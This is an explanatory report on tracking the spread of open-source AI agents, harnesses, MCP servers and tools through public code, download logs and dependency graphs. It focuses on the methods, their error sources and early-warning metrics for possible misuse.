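# Tracking the spread of capable open-source AI agents through public code

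## What public code records, and what an early warning would be

Researchers can measure how widely AI agents have spread by studying the public records of software development. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions towards a goal as well as answer questions. The programs that turn a model into an agent are often open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and change them. Developers keep these programs on code hosts such as GitHub and distribute them through package registries such as PyPI and npm. Both hold dated public records of when software appeared, what other software it builds on, and how often people downloaded it. Researchers had used such records for two decades to study ordinary software, and around 2025 they began to apply the same methods to agents.

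If a tool that makes fraud or hacking easier spreads through public code before criminals use it widely, the records might show the spread early enough for someone to act.

### A small project, from first commit to first thousand users

Mara, an invented student, writes a Python program called datefix that repairs the dates in messy spreadsheets. She puts it in a repository on GitHub, which is a project folder that also stores the earlier versions of every file. Each time she saves a change to the repository, she makes a commit, which carries a unique ID, her name and the time. If the repository were private, only she and the people she picked could see it, but she makes it public, so strangers can read the code and its history.

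In the second week, one of those strangers gives datefix a star, which GitHub's glossary describes as a bookmark or a sign of appreciation. Giving a star takes one click, and a person can do it without ever running the program. Another stranger wants datefix to handle Japanese dates. He makes a fork, which is his own copy of the repository, and writes the extra code there. He then sends Mara a pull request, a proposal to add his changes to her original, and she accepts it.

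Anyone who wanted datefix used to have to copy the folder. In the second month, Mara uploads it to PyPI, the main package registry for Python, and people can now install it with one typed command. Each time PyPI sends out the file, a public log records the time, project, version and installer. The log counts downloads rather than people, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists several reasons to distrust the totals: a copy saved on the user's own machine lowers the count, mirrors (servers that keep copies of the whole registry) can push it either way, and some people run scripts to inflate it. The company behind npm, the JavaScript registry, gave a similar warning in *numeric precision matters* (2014). Its count includes every package file its servers send out, whether to a human, a build server or a robot that downloads everything for analysis.

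Then the developer of a popular reporting package adds datefix to the list of things her package needs. Datefix is now a dependency of the reporting package, and the reporting package is a dependent of datefix. Whoever installs the reporting package also gets datefix, usually without knowing. Weekly downloads of datefix jump from 300 to 20,000 without Mara doing anything.

Mara has no way to tell when datefix gets its thousandth user. She might see 240 stars, 15 forks, 9 dependents and 90,000 downloads, but none of these is a count of users, and there is no formula for calculating the number of users from them.

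Anyone who searches public code for the next important agent is looking for a few active projects among a very large number of inactive ones. GitHub hosted some 630 million projects in October 2025 and gained another 230 every minute, according to *GitHub* (2025), a report by the news site heise. An older study, *The promises and perils of mining GitHub*, found that most projects there were personal and inactive, and that people also used the site for free storage and web hosting.

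### An agent and its parts

Now suppose that Jonas, who uses datefix, notices that it reads 3/4 as 4 March when his British colleagues meant 3 April. He opens a coding agent, describes the bug and types a request for a fix. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, break what follows into four steps:

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends the model the task. It also supplies a list of the available tools.
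2. The harness checks the model's reply for a tool call (a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools) or for a statement that the task is complete.
3. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool. For a sensitive one it may first ask Jonas for permission.
4. If the task is not complete, the harness adds the reply and the tool's result to the conversation and starts again.

In Jonas's case, the model might use a search tool to find the code that reads dates, edit that code, and then run the project's tests. Two tests fail, the error messages are added to the conversation, the model edits the code again, and the tests pass. The agent can then commit the change and open a pull request, which Mara reviews as she would anyone else's.

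The model itself only produces text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. People disagree about what the harness includes, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the term has no single definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) probably sets the strictest test, which requires four things while the task is running: a loop, an interface to tools, some way of choosing what text the model sees at each turn, and controls such as limits and checks.

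Mini-SWE-agent, one of eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, is about 100 lines long, yet its reported results on a standard bug-fixing benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Harnesses this small are hard to track because a competent programmer can rewrite 100 lines from scratch in an afternoon, and no public record links the rewritten version to the original.

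An agent framework, such as LangChain or AutoGen, is a library of ready-made parts for building an agent. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, report more than 100 open-source frameworks on GitHub, with over 400,000 stars and 70,000 forks among them. Developers import a framework into their own programs, whereas users work inside a harness as it comes. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of their eleven harnesses imports a general-purpose framework, so a researcher who counted only projects that depend on LangChain would miss all of them. They also found the distinction blurring in 2026, as framework companies release harnesses and harness makers let developers import theirs as libraries.

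Some tools come with the harness, but agents often get others through an MCP server, a small program that offers tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. If Jonas's company collects its error reports with the service Sentry, he can connect the agent to Sentry's server and let it look up the bug. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives Sentry as its example of a remote server, which runs on the provider's platform, while a local server runs on the user's machine. In either case, the agent's program requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it expects. An outsider can use those descriptions to catalogue what agents can do.

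A skill is even simpler. In the Agent Skills format, it is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts for the agent to run. Jonas's firm could write a skill with its house rules for dates, and the agent would load the full instructions only when a task needed them. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December.

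Only some of this is public code. All the frameworks that Wang and colleagues counted are public. Some harnesses are open source, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and the independent OpenHands, but Anthropic has not published the source of Claude Code, so Barbaste and colleagues had to work from a snapshot in circulation. Many local MCP servers reach their users as public packages or repositories, whereas a remote server's code may stay on the provider's machines. A skill is public if its writer posts it, and Jonas's firm would presumably keep its own private. Some companies release their models' trained parameters for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others only sell access, and much of what an agent can do depends on which model its user chooses.

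### Mining software repositories

The research method behind this is called "mining software repositories". Researchers write programs that collect the records of many projects, clean them, and look for patterns in how people build and change software. The field held its first workshop in Edinburgh in 2004. Hassan, Holt and Mockus's *Report on MSR 2004* lists the data researchers used at the time: code change histories, bug reports, and archived messages between developers.

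The first uses were modest and meant to help the people who wrote the software. Hassan's *Mining Software Repositories to Assist Developers and Support Managers* (2006) reviews early studies that used change histories to find hidden dependencies within a program, and others that predicted bugs and project effort. One paper at the Edinburgh workshop examined the history of a large telephone system and found that a one-line change had a less than 4 percent chance of introducing an error.

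Hassan's "Top Ten List" is close to an early warning. It identifies the ten parts of a program most likely to show a fault in the near future, and it updates as developers make changes. He compares it to predicting where rain will fall in the next few days, including places that are usually dry. Tracking agents poses much the same problem, which is to pick out the few new tools that are about to matter from a great many, nearly all of them harmless.

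The participants in 2004 already worried about the unknown quality of the data they extracted, and they noted that some of what developers do is never recorded in a repository. Hassan adds that companies mostly refused access to their records, so the field developed by studying open-source projects.

Earlier AI coding assistants suggested lines of code inside an editor, and nobody could later tell those lines from ones a person had typed. Coding agents tend to leave traces, such as a configuration file in the repository or a line in a commit that credits the agent as co-author. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to estimate that 22 to 29 percent of the GitHub projects it sampled had adopted coding agents by February 2026, even though users can switch off the commit traces.

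### From publication to misuse

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a chain of events leading to harm: someone develops an AI system, it becomes available to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and then a wider impact. For software in public repositories, it helps to divide the middle of this chain into smaller steps, because different records provide evidence about different steps.

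| Stage | What happens | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A developer makes the code public | Dates of commits and of uploads to a registry |
| Noticed | Other people find it and take an interest | Stars |
| Installed | People or machines fetch it, or other software comes to need it | Downloads and dependents |
| Run | Someone puts the agent to work | Traces in repositories |
| Misused | Someone does harm with it | Normally none |

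Moving from one row to the next always takes an inference. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which gathered 177,436 public MCP tools, treats downloads of MCP servers as evidence of the tasks that agents are carrying out. This is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that installed servers are run, and that assumption is shaky because the counts include downloads by bots and build servers.

The "run" stage leaves a trace in public code when an agent works on code and its user then makes that code public. An agent that sends fraudulent emails does not need to make a commit. The evidence is therefore most plentiful for ordinary programming and nearly absent for the uses that a warning system most needs to detect. People normally learn of misuse from other sources, such as a victim's complaint, a security company's investigation, or the logs of the company whose model the attacker used. Not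 everyone passes through the stages in order, either. A criminal can copy a repository without starring it, run it on a rented server, and leave no public trace between the repository's publication and the crime.

### The parts of an early warning

An early warning is a prediction that someone can check afterwards. To be checkable, it needs a stated event, a signal, a threshold, a lead time, and known rates of hits and false alarms.

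An institute might want early warning of harm from a tool that lets agents send text messages in bulk. The event it warns of must have a date and must be something that might not happen. "Police or a security company report a fraud committed with this tool within six months" meets this standard, but "the tool becomes dangerous" is too vague. The signal is what the institute measures, in this case weekly downloads. The threshold is the level of the signal that sets off the alarm, and the lead time is the gap between the alarm and the event. If downloads pass 10,000 on 1 March and 50,000 on 5 April, and the first report of fraud appears on 12 April, the lead time is 42 days with a threshold of 10,000 and 7 days with a threshold of 50,000.

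Even the 42 days may flatter the alarm. The fraud began before anyone reported it, possibly before 1 March.

For hits and false alarms the field has two standard measures, which Hassan and Xie (2008), in *Mining Software Engineering Data*, define for predicting which parts of a program a developer will have to change. Carried over to warnings, they are:

- recall = events that an alarm preceded ÷ all events
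- precision = alarms that an event followed ÷ all alarms

Suppose 1,000 new tools appear in a year and criminals misuse 10 of them. An alarm flags 50 tools, including 8 of those 10. Its recall is 8/10, or 80 percent, but its precision is 8/50, or 16 percent, so 42 of the 50 alarms are false. The alarm also correctly leaves 948 of the 990 harmless tools unflagged, about 96 percent, but that figure would be misleading if quoted alone. Because misuse is rare, even a small error rate among the harmless tools produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For comparison, Hassan and Xie cite work from 2005 on predicting code changes that reached a recall of up to 44 percent with a precision of around 30 percent, on a problem with far more past examples to learn from.

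Whether 16 percent is good enough depends on who receives the alarm and what they do with it. A government institute might only need to read the code and test the tool, and it can do that 50 times a year. *How are AI agents used?* describes a trial of this kind. As part of a monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, researchers tracked tools that let agents make financial transactions. Defenders, such as a bank's security staff, could tighten their checks on the kind of message the tool sends, but they need weeks of notice and will start ignoring the alarms if most are false.

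Registries and code hosts have the most direct power, since they can delete a package or disable a repository within hours. They also have the most to lose from a false alarm. If they acted on all 50, they would take down 42 harmless projects, and they might not stop the other 8. npm pointed out in 2014 that dozens of servers outside its control copy a new package as soon as the developer publishes it.

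## Listing agents and tools and sorting them by what they can do

Tracking the spread of agents requires a list of the agents and tools to track. Making one takes six steps: choose what to count, search for it, remove duplicates, verify that each entry is what it appears to be, sort the entries by what they can do, and check the sorting against human judgement. The main worked example in this section is *How are AI agents used?*, which Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, released in March 2026.

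### Choosing what to count

A list of agents is short and not very informative. Stein cites an index of 67 deployed agent systems, three quarters of which specialise in software engineering or computer use. Jonas's coding agent would have the same entry whether he used it to repair dates or to send a million fraudulent messages. Frameworks are easy to find through package registries, but knowing that a program uses LangChain reveals even less about its purpose.

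MCP servers are more specific. Each one typically connects an agent to a single thing, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. A server also has a creation date and often a download count. Tools are more specific still. A file server may have one tool that reads files and another that deletes them, and a monitor needs to tell them apart. Researchers therefore tend to collect servers and then break them down into tools. However, dates, stars and downloads describe the whole server, so anyone matching them to what the tools can do has to guess which tools people used.

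Skills may turn out to be a better unit to track than tools. An agent that controls a browser can do much of what a person can do on the web, so you can't tell much from its tools about the work it actually does. A skill is more specific because it sets out the steps of a particular job. Stein suggests tracking skills for this reason.

### Searching, removing duplicates and verifying

Stein searched GitHub for repositories that had at least one star and the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (the page that introduces a project), and added more servers from Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers. Stein also checked two well-known lists on GitHub, but the first two sources already included all 1,366 servers on them. This suggests that the collection covers well-known servers well, but it doesn't show how many obscure ones are missing.

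A single directory usually misses many servers. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) gathered over 10,000 servers and compared three of its source directories, MCP.so, Pulse and Glama. Only 862 servers were in all three, while 3,494 were only in MCP.so. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), one Chinese marketplace supplied a third of the listings collected from 17 marketplaces. Stein searched no Chinese directory, though the GitHub search will have found some of the same servers.

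Searching more directories turns up more duplicates. In *MCPZoo*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced 129,059 listings from eight directories to 56,053 distinct servers. They first standardized the web addresses so that different spellings of the same address counted once. Then they converted text from each server's code and configuration files into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. Finally, they grouped servers with nearly identical vectors and kept one from each group.

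Tang and colleagues merged only the listings that led to the same repository, which cut 368,754 listings to 124,267 servers. Wu's team would probably count a server and a copy with a different logo as one server, and Tang's team would count them as two. Both counts are valid, but anyone monitoring spread should keep a record of the copies, since copying is a sign that people want the server.

To verify the entries, Stein had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each README, decide whether the project was an MCP server, and extract its tools. Stein kept only servers that clearly described their tools. Together, the filters cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, about a quarter of them, with 177,436 tools in total.

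This step depends on how developers describe their tools. A README may advertise tools that do not work, and a developer could keep a fraud tool off the list by describing it vaguely. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the source code, which gave them about 12 tools per server against Stein's 9. Wu and colleagues tried to run their 56,053 servers, but only 16,356, or 29 percent, started up and returned a list of tools. Some of the others may have failed only because the researchers lacked a required password or setting.

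### Sorting the tools, and checking the sorting

Stein again used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools in several ways. The most important label is a tool's direct effect. A perception tool, such as a web search, reads or fetches something. A reasoning tool, such as a calculator, analyses or plans. An action tool changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money.

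A second label separates narrow tools, such as one that can only send cryptocurrency through one company's service, from general-purpose tools, such as one that can click anywhere on a screen. Stein gave this label to whole servers, reasoning that all the tools on a server usually work in the same environment.

The stakes of a tool are harder to judge, and Stein estimated them indirectly through O\*NET, a US government database that describes 18,796 work tasks. Because the full list is too long for a model to process at once, the model chose a task for each tool in steps. It picked one of 12 broad areas of work, then one of about 33 clusters within that area, then one of about 47 tasks within that cluster. Each task belongs to an occupation, and O\*NET has survey scores from 0 to 100 for how much workers' decisions in that occupation affect other people and their employer. Scores above 75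 count as high stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium.

A tool therefore gets the same stakes as the job it resembles, whatever the tool does. Medical tools, for example, tend to process images and do not authorise prescriptions, but they still get the stakes of a medical occupation.

Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning then labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. Six labelled 100 servers each, and eight labelled 100 tools each.

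| Label | Agreement between people and model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action (tools) | 81% | 0.7 |
| Broad area of work (tools) | 74% | 0.57 |
| Broad area of work (servers) | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow or general purpose (servers) | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far a group of raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

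Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random labelling. Suppose two people each label servers at random, calling 80 percent narrow and 20 percent general. They will agree on 68 percent of the servers by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 78 percent, which sounds good, kappa is only (0.78 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.31, less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

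The percentages in the table compare people with the model, while Stein describes kappa as agreement across the human raters. A kappa of 0.3 for narrow or general purpose means that educated people who read the same description often disagree about which it is. Kappa is low partly because most servers are narrow, which makes chance agreement high. But it also suggests that the distinction is vague, which a better model would not fix.

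Labels this weak can't justify flagging an individual server. Totals can still be reliable when many individual labels are wrong, provided that the errors go in both directions and no single entry counts for much. The label for perception, reasoning or action is much more reliable, and Stein's main result depends on it. The stakes label is probably the weakest, because the model has to pick the right task out of 18,796. At the lower levels of the task hierarchy, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed less than 70 percent of the time.

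### The shift from reading to acting

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. (The institute's summary of *How are AI agents used?* gives the starting figure as 24 percent.) General-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer drove most of the rise. General-purpose tools of all kinds rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads. Over the year to February 2026, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000, and monthly downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million.

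Half of all published tools are perception tools and 36 percent are action tools. Software and IT tools make up 67 percent of published tools, but servers that mainly offer them account for 90 percent of server downloads. Most action tools are for medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicts, including payment tools.

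The download figures cover only the 3,854 of 19,388 servers that Stein could match to packages on npm or PyPI. Remote servers have no installs to count, and neither do servers that people copy straight from GitHub. Stein also looked at Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers. IT tools made up about 80 percent of use there, so the download data seems to lean somewhat towards developers.

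Stein also had to estimate tool use from server downloads, and did so by assuming that each install of a server meant one use of every tool on it. If a search server has one perception tool, a browser server has 12 action tools and 4 perception tools, and each is installed 1,000 times, this assumption gives 17,000 tool uses, of which 12,000, or 71 percent, are actions. Yet half of the installs were of a server that cannot act, and the people who installed the browser server may have used it mostly to read pages. The assumption gives the most weight to servers with many tools, which raises the share of whichever category those servers fall into.

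Stein read each server's README only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones, so the labels behind the November 2024 figure describe servers as they were almost a year later. If some of them gained action tools in the meantime, the true figure was below 27 percent and the rise was steeper.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers, with 13 accounting for 79 percent of npm downloads and another 13 for 43 percent of PyPI downloads. Stein acknowledges that the whole trend would shift if the model mislabelled one of these. Servers from registered companies show the same rise, with action tools going from 21 to 71 percent, but this check is far from independent because those servers account for 45 million of the study's 78 million downloads.

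A rise of 38 percentage points on the most reliable label is still too large to dismiss, so developers very probably did move towards servers that let agents act. This doesn't mean that 65 percent of what agents do is action, because nobody counted the calls.

### Why other lists give a different picture

In September 2026 the AI company Cohere published a much larger corpus in *Automation's Early Footprint*. Its researchers had collected 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers from seven public directories that May. For each tool, they found the closest O\*NET task and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task. Tools failed if they only inform a person or handle one step of a process that a person still coordinates. Only 2.6 percent of the tools, about 18,000, passed. Of 923 occupations, 419 had no tools.

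| List | Date | Servers | Tools | Where the tools came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | December 2025 | 56,053 | not counted | – |
| *How are AI agents used?* | February 2026 | 19,388 | 177,436 | READMEs |
| Cohere | May 2026 | 123,069 | 696,291 | Directory listings |
| Tang and colleagues | October 2026 | 124,267 | 1,328,233 | Source code |

One study finds that agents are moving rapidly from reading to acting, and the other finds that hardly any tools can do a piece of human work. Both can be true because the researchers asked different questions. Stein had the model assign each tool to the closest kind of work, even if the match was poor. Cohere had the model judge whether each tool does a whole task by itself, so a tool could match no task.

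Stein's method would label the search, editing and testing tools in Jonas's agent as software tools, and at least one of them as an action tool. All three would presumably fail Cohere's test because none of them fixes a bug alone, even though the agent fixed Jonas's bug by using them in turn. Cohere grouped the tools that failed into 1,136 categories, and in 693 of these the tools also do recognisable work, but in smaller pieces than O\*NET records.

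The 2.6 percent figure offers little reassurance to anyone looking for early warning signs. It counts only tools that do a whole job on their own, but agents are built to combine tools that each do part of one. An agent could run a fraud using a search tool, a tool that writes to a spreadsheet and a tool that sends text messages, even if none of them counted toward the 2.6 percent.

Cohere calls 2.6 percent a floor because companies keep many tools private and the count can only miss tools. This reasoning holds for the number of tools but is doubtful for the percentage, which unseen tools would raise only if they passed the test more often than public ones do. Cohere suggests that private tools more often do the back-office work that O\*NET describes, which is plausible but untested.

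The share of software tools also depends on how the researcher defines the category. Stein puts it at 67 percent. Tang and colleagues put it at 15 percent and conclude that MCP has outgrown software development. But they have separate domains for infrastructure, data, security, artificial intelligence and the web, and much of what falls into those would fit Stein's single area for designing, implementing and maintaining IT systems. A tool that queries a database, for example, could count as software for Stein and as data for Tang and colleagues. The gap between the two figures is therefore poor evidence that agents have moved into other kinds of work.

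Tang and colleagues also count distinct capabilities, which is more useful to a monitor. They sorted the tools into a tree with 58,915 end points, each meant to hold tools that do the same thing. For example, the end point for sending an email through Gmail holds 18 tools from different servers. In a check of 200 tools, 87 percent were in the right place. About 98.5 percent of the sorted tools have at least one alternative, and 74 percent have 20 or more, so a registry that deletes a risky tool will usually leave others that do the same job. But about a quarter of the capabilities have only one tool, and it might be worth a monitor's attention when a second appears.

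### How quickly a list goes out of date

The Model Context Protocol has an official registry of servers. Stein used Smithery in February 2026 partly because the official registry was about a tenth the size. By August the registry held 21,643 servers and 72,606 records of published versions, according to a full download by Kraishan (2026) in *Same Name, Different Server*. *MCP Registry Census* (2026), a daily count of the same registry, gives 25,423 servers for 28 August. Some of the difference may come from how the two sources count, but the registry is growing so fast that a snapshot can be thousands of servers short within weeks.

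The entries also change. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or network addresses between versions. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, that is, every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day of publication.

The 51.1 percent figure excludes servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, the share is 21 percent. Most of the silent changes are rewritten descriptions, and many of those presumably just improve the wording. The 370 servers that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan expects most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

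The figures are too low in another way. The registry does not store the list of tools, so a server can gain a tool that deletes files without any change in its registry entry. A monitor that labelled the server "perception" in October would keep that label until someone fetched the tools again. Anyone maintaining such a list needs to fetch the tools on a schedule and save each dated copy, because old versions are not available from the registry.

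### Estimating how many servers the lists miss

Biologists have a method for counting fish that they cannot see, called capture-recapture. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 50 and find marks on 10. Since a fifth of the second catch has marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the lake, which would then hold about 500. In general:

total ≈ first catch × second catch ÷ number in both

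Two lists of MCP servers can serve as the two catches. Wu and colleagues list 56,053 servers and Cohere lists 123,069. Cohere reports that its corpus includes 85 percent of Wu's servers, or about 47,600. The estimate is therefore 56,053 × 123,069 ÷ 47,600, or about 145,000 public servers. Cohere would be missing about 22,000 of them, including about 13,000 that are on neither list.

However, Cohere's figures are not quite consistent. It also reports having "roughly 66,000" servers that Wu's list lacks, but if the two lists share 47,600 servers, that number should be about 75,400. If 66,000 were right, about 57,000 of Cohere's servers would be on Wu's list, which has only 56,053 entries.

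There are at least two possible explanations. Wu's team merged near-identical copies, so several of Cohere's servers may match one of theirs, and both figures could be correct. Or Cohere may have subtracted Wu's whole list from its own, which gives 67,000. The estimate depends only on the 85 percent figure, so it holds if that figure is correct. If the lists overlapped completely, the estimate would fall to 123,000 and Cohere would appear to have missed nothing.

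Even with the right overlap, 145,000 is probably too low. The method assumes that being on one list makes a server no more likely to be on the other. But both teams took their servers from public directories, so a server that its author submitted widely is likely to be on both lists, and one that its author never submitted is likely to be on neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, which lowers the estimate. If Cohere had 85 percent of the servers on Wu's list but only 60 percent of all public servers, the true total would be about 205,000.

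There is direct evidence of servers outside the directories. For *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched directories, package registries and public code, and found 78,302 candidate servers. Their dataset contains 65,233 directory listings, so at least 13,000 candidates have no directory listing. Some of those will be false positives, and the team has not yet measured how many of its candidates are real servers.

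One error instead pushes the estimate up. The two lists are five months apart, and any server that disappeared in that time counts as one that Cohere missed. In Kraishan's census, 2,548 of the 17,190 servers with a GitHub address pointed to a repository that no longer existed or was no longer public. That is 15 percent, the same as the share of Wu's servers that Cohere lacks, so disappearances might explain much of the gap.

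Tang and colleagues found 124,267 servers later in 2026, which is consistent with the estimate but does not confirm it. They searched 17 marketplaces, compared with Cohere's seven, and found about the same number of servers, although they excluded those without public source code. This suggests that searching more directories would add few new servers, but it is little help in estimating how many servers are not listed in any directory.

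### Star minimums, search limits and survivors

Researchers often drop projects with few stars to exclude toys and abandoned experiments. In *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving*, Majidi, Morovati and colleagues (2026) looked for software that runs language models efficiently and found 439 repositories, of which 26 remained after they required 500 stars. The usual minimum for MCP servers is lower, and *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes two earlier studies that required ten stars. Even so, only 13,966 of the 78,302 candidates that Tounoussi and colleagues found were on GitHub with at least ten stars. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star, and 7,156 had none, so even Stein's minimum of one star would exclude those.

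A minimum star count is reasonable for a study of well-made software, but it delays an early warning because every project starts with no stars. A monitor with a ten-star minimum loses any lead time it might have had before a project gets its tenth star.

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query. A researcher who overlooks this limit gets only the first 1,000 matches, which are not a random sample. Majidi and colleagues got around the limit when they searched for files that use a given framework by running a separate query for each 500-byte range of file sizes, about 1,000 queries per framework.

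The hardest error to notice is survivorship, which means studying only what lasted long enough to be found. To study how servers change over time, *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 3,858 entries from three sources and discarded those that could not be made to run, which left 515 servers. Those servers have 9,273 versions among them, but servers that still run are likely to be the ones with careful owners.

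Survivorship also affects growth curves. Stein dated each server by its creation date but collected the older ones only in October 2025, so a server that appeared in January 2025 and vanished in June is missing from the January count. The growth from 4,900 tools to 177,000 is partly real and partly due to early servers disappearing before they were collected, and the data are not enough to separate the two.

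Some servers disappear far faster than that. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for live MCP servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third scan, 193 (41.6 percent) were missing three days later, though some may only have been offline temporarily. A monthly snapshot would miss most servers that exist for only a few days, and someone running a server for fraud has good reason to take it down that soon.

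## Following dependencies to see how far a framework has spread

A list of frameworks shows only what developers could use. Dependencies are better evidence of what they do use, because a program that uses a framework normally has to name it in a file. A researcher can build a dependency graph by linking every package to the packages it needs, and anyone with the graph can count how much other software relies on a given framework.

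### Building a dependency graph

Kikas, Gousios and colleagues (2017), in *Structure and Evolution of Package Dependency Networks*, built graphs of this kind for JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. It takes four steps:

1. Read the declared requirements. Most projects have a file that lists the packages they need, such as package.json for JavaScript. For projects on GitHub, the researchers read every past revision of this file, so that they could reconstruct the graph for earlier months.
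2. Resolve the versions. Only about a fifth of JavaScript requirements name an exact version. Most of the rest give a range. For example, "^1.2.3" means the newest version from 1.2.3 up to, but not including, 2.0. The researchers looked up which versions existed when a project came out and picked the newest one that fitted.
3. Link each release to the releases it needs.
4. Follow the links backwards from a package to count its dependents. A direct dependent names the package in its own file. An indirect dependent needs it only because something else it uses needs it.

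Suppose a registry holds just six packages. Mara's datefix and an agent framework called agentkit both need textkit, which cleans up text. The reporting package, reportkit, needs datefix. Of the two finished agents, mailbot needs agentkit and reportkit, and shopbot needs only agentkit.

| Package | Direct dependents | Indirect dependents | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| textkit | datefix, agentkit | reportkit, mailbot, shopbot | 5 |
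| datefix | reportkit | mailbot | 2 |
| agentkit | mailbot, shopbot | none | 2 |
| reportkit | mailbot | none | 1 |
| mailbot | none | none | 0 |
| shopbot | none | none | 0 |

The last column shows each package's reach, which *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) defines as all the packages that depend on it, directly or indirectly. Two paths lead from mailbot to textkit, one through agentkit and one through reportkit and datefix, but mailbot counts only once towards textkit's reach. Following the links forwards, from a package to its dependencies, gives the packages that a user implicitly trusts. Anyone who installs mailbot trusts four other packages, although its developer listed only two as dependencies.

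Tracing dependencies is harder because they can change between versions. Suppose Mara rewrites datefix so that version 2 no longer needs textkit, but reportkit stays on version 1. A graph of only the newest releases would miss that reportkit still depends on textkit. A graph that merges all versions would still count reportkit as a dependent of textkit even after reportkit moves to version 2 of datefix. Kikas and colleagues avoided both errors by representing every release separately, which meant handling 1.3 million releases for about 247,000 JavaScript projects. Their graph is still approximate because they resolved each requirement separately, whereas a real installer has to find versions that satisfy all the requirements together.

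Whether to use reach or direct dependents depends on the question. The developers of mailbot and shopbot chose agentkit, so its two direct dependents are evidence that people are building agents with it. Textkit has a much larger reach, but shopbot's developer may never have heard of it. Reach is the better measure of how much software would break or become open to attack if something went wrong with a package.

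### What the graphs showed about ordinary software

Most of a typical program's dependencies are indirect. Kikas and colleagues found that the average JavaScript project with any dependencies had 34.3 in April 2015, counting indirect ones, and 54.6 a year later. A minority of projects with many dependencies raise the average, and the median in 2016 was 17. One release of a small package, string_decoder, had 39 direct dependents and 303,116 in total, counting every release separately. That total was 23 percent of all the JavaScript releases in the dependency graph.

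*An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (Decan, Mens and Grosjean, 2017) covered more than 830,000 packages in seven registries, using monthly snapshots of the newest releases. All seven registries were growing, npm exponentially and Rust's registry linearly. Use was also concentrated. In npm, 6 percent of the packages that had any dependents accounted for more than 80 percent of all direct dependents.

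One measure of fragility is the number of packages that at least 5 percent of a registry depends on, directly or indirectly. In January 2017, Rust's registry had 99 of these among its 7,421 packages. Such packages are often deep in the dependency graph. An npm package called co had 2,507 direct dependents and 51,497 indirect ones, and more than half of the indirect ones were at least five links away from it.

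Zimmermann and colleagues used the same kind of graph, with 676,539 npm packages and 4.5 million links, to study security. They found that installing an average package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who can publish new versions. npm does not separate packages' privileges, so any of the 79 could read the user's files.

In March 2016, the developer of left-pad, an npm package a few lines long, removed it from the registry. According to Decan and colleagues, this broke more than 5,000 packages, over 2 percent of npm at the time, and some of their maintainers had not known that they depended on left-pad. npm recorded hundreds of failures a minute. The failures spread along the links of the dependency graph, which is good evidence that indirect dependencies are real.

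The other incident involved Log4j, a Java library that records what a program is doing. In December 2021 its developers disclosed a flaw, known as Log4Shell, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Nothing had been removed this time, so companies couldn't tell from broken software whether they were affected. They had to search their software for Log4j, which another package had often brought in.

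Following dependencies can be hard because a project may have many more indirect dependencies than direct ones. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) describes a typical Java project that declares 8 packages and brings in more than 100 others. Arafat took 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and calculated each project's ratio of indirect to direct dependencies. The average was 24.7 for Maven, the main Java registry, 4.3 for npm and 1.5 for PyPI.

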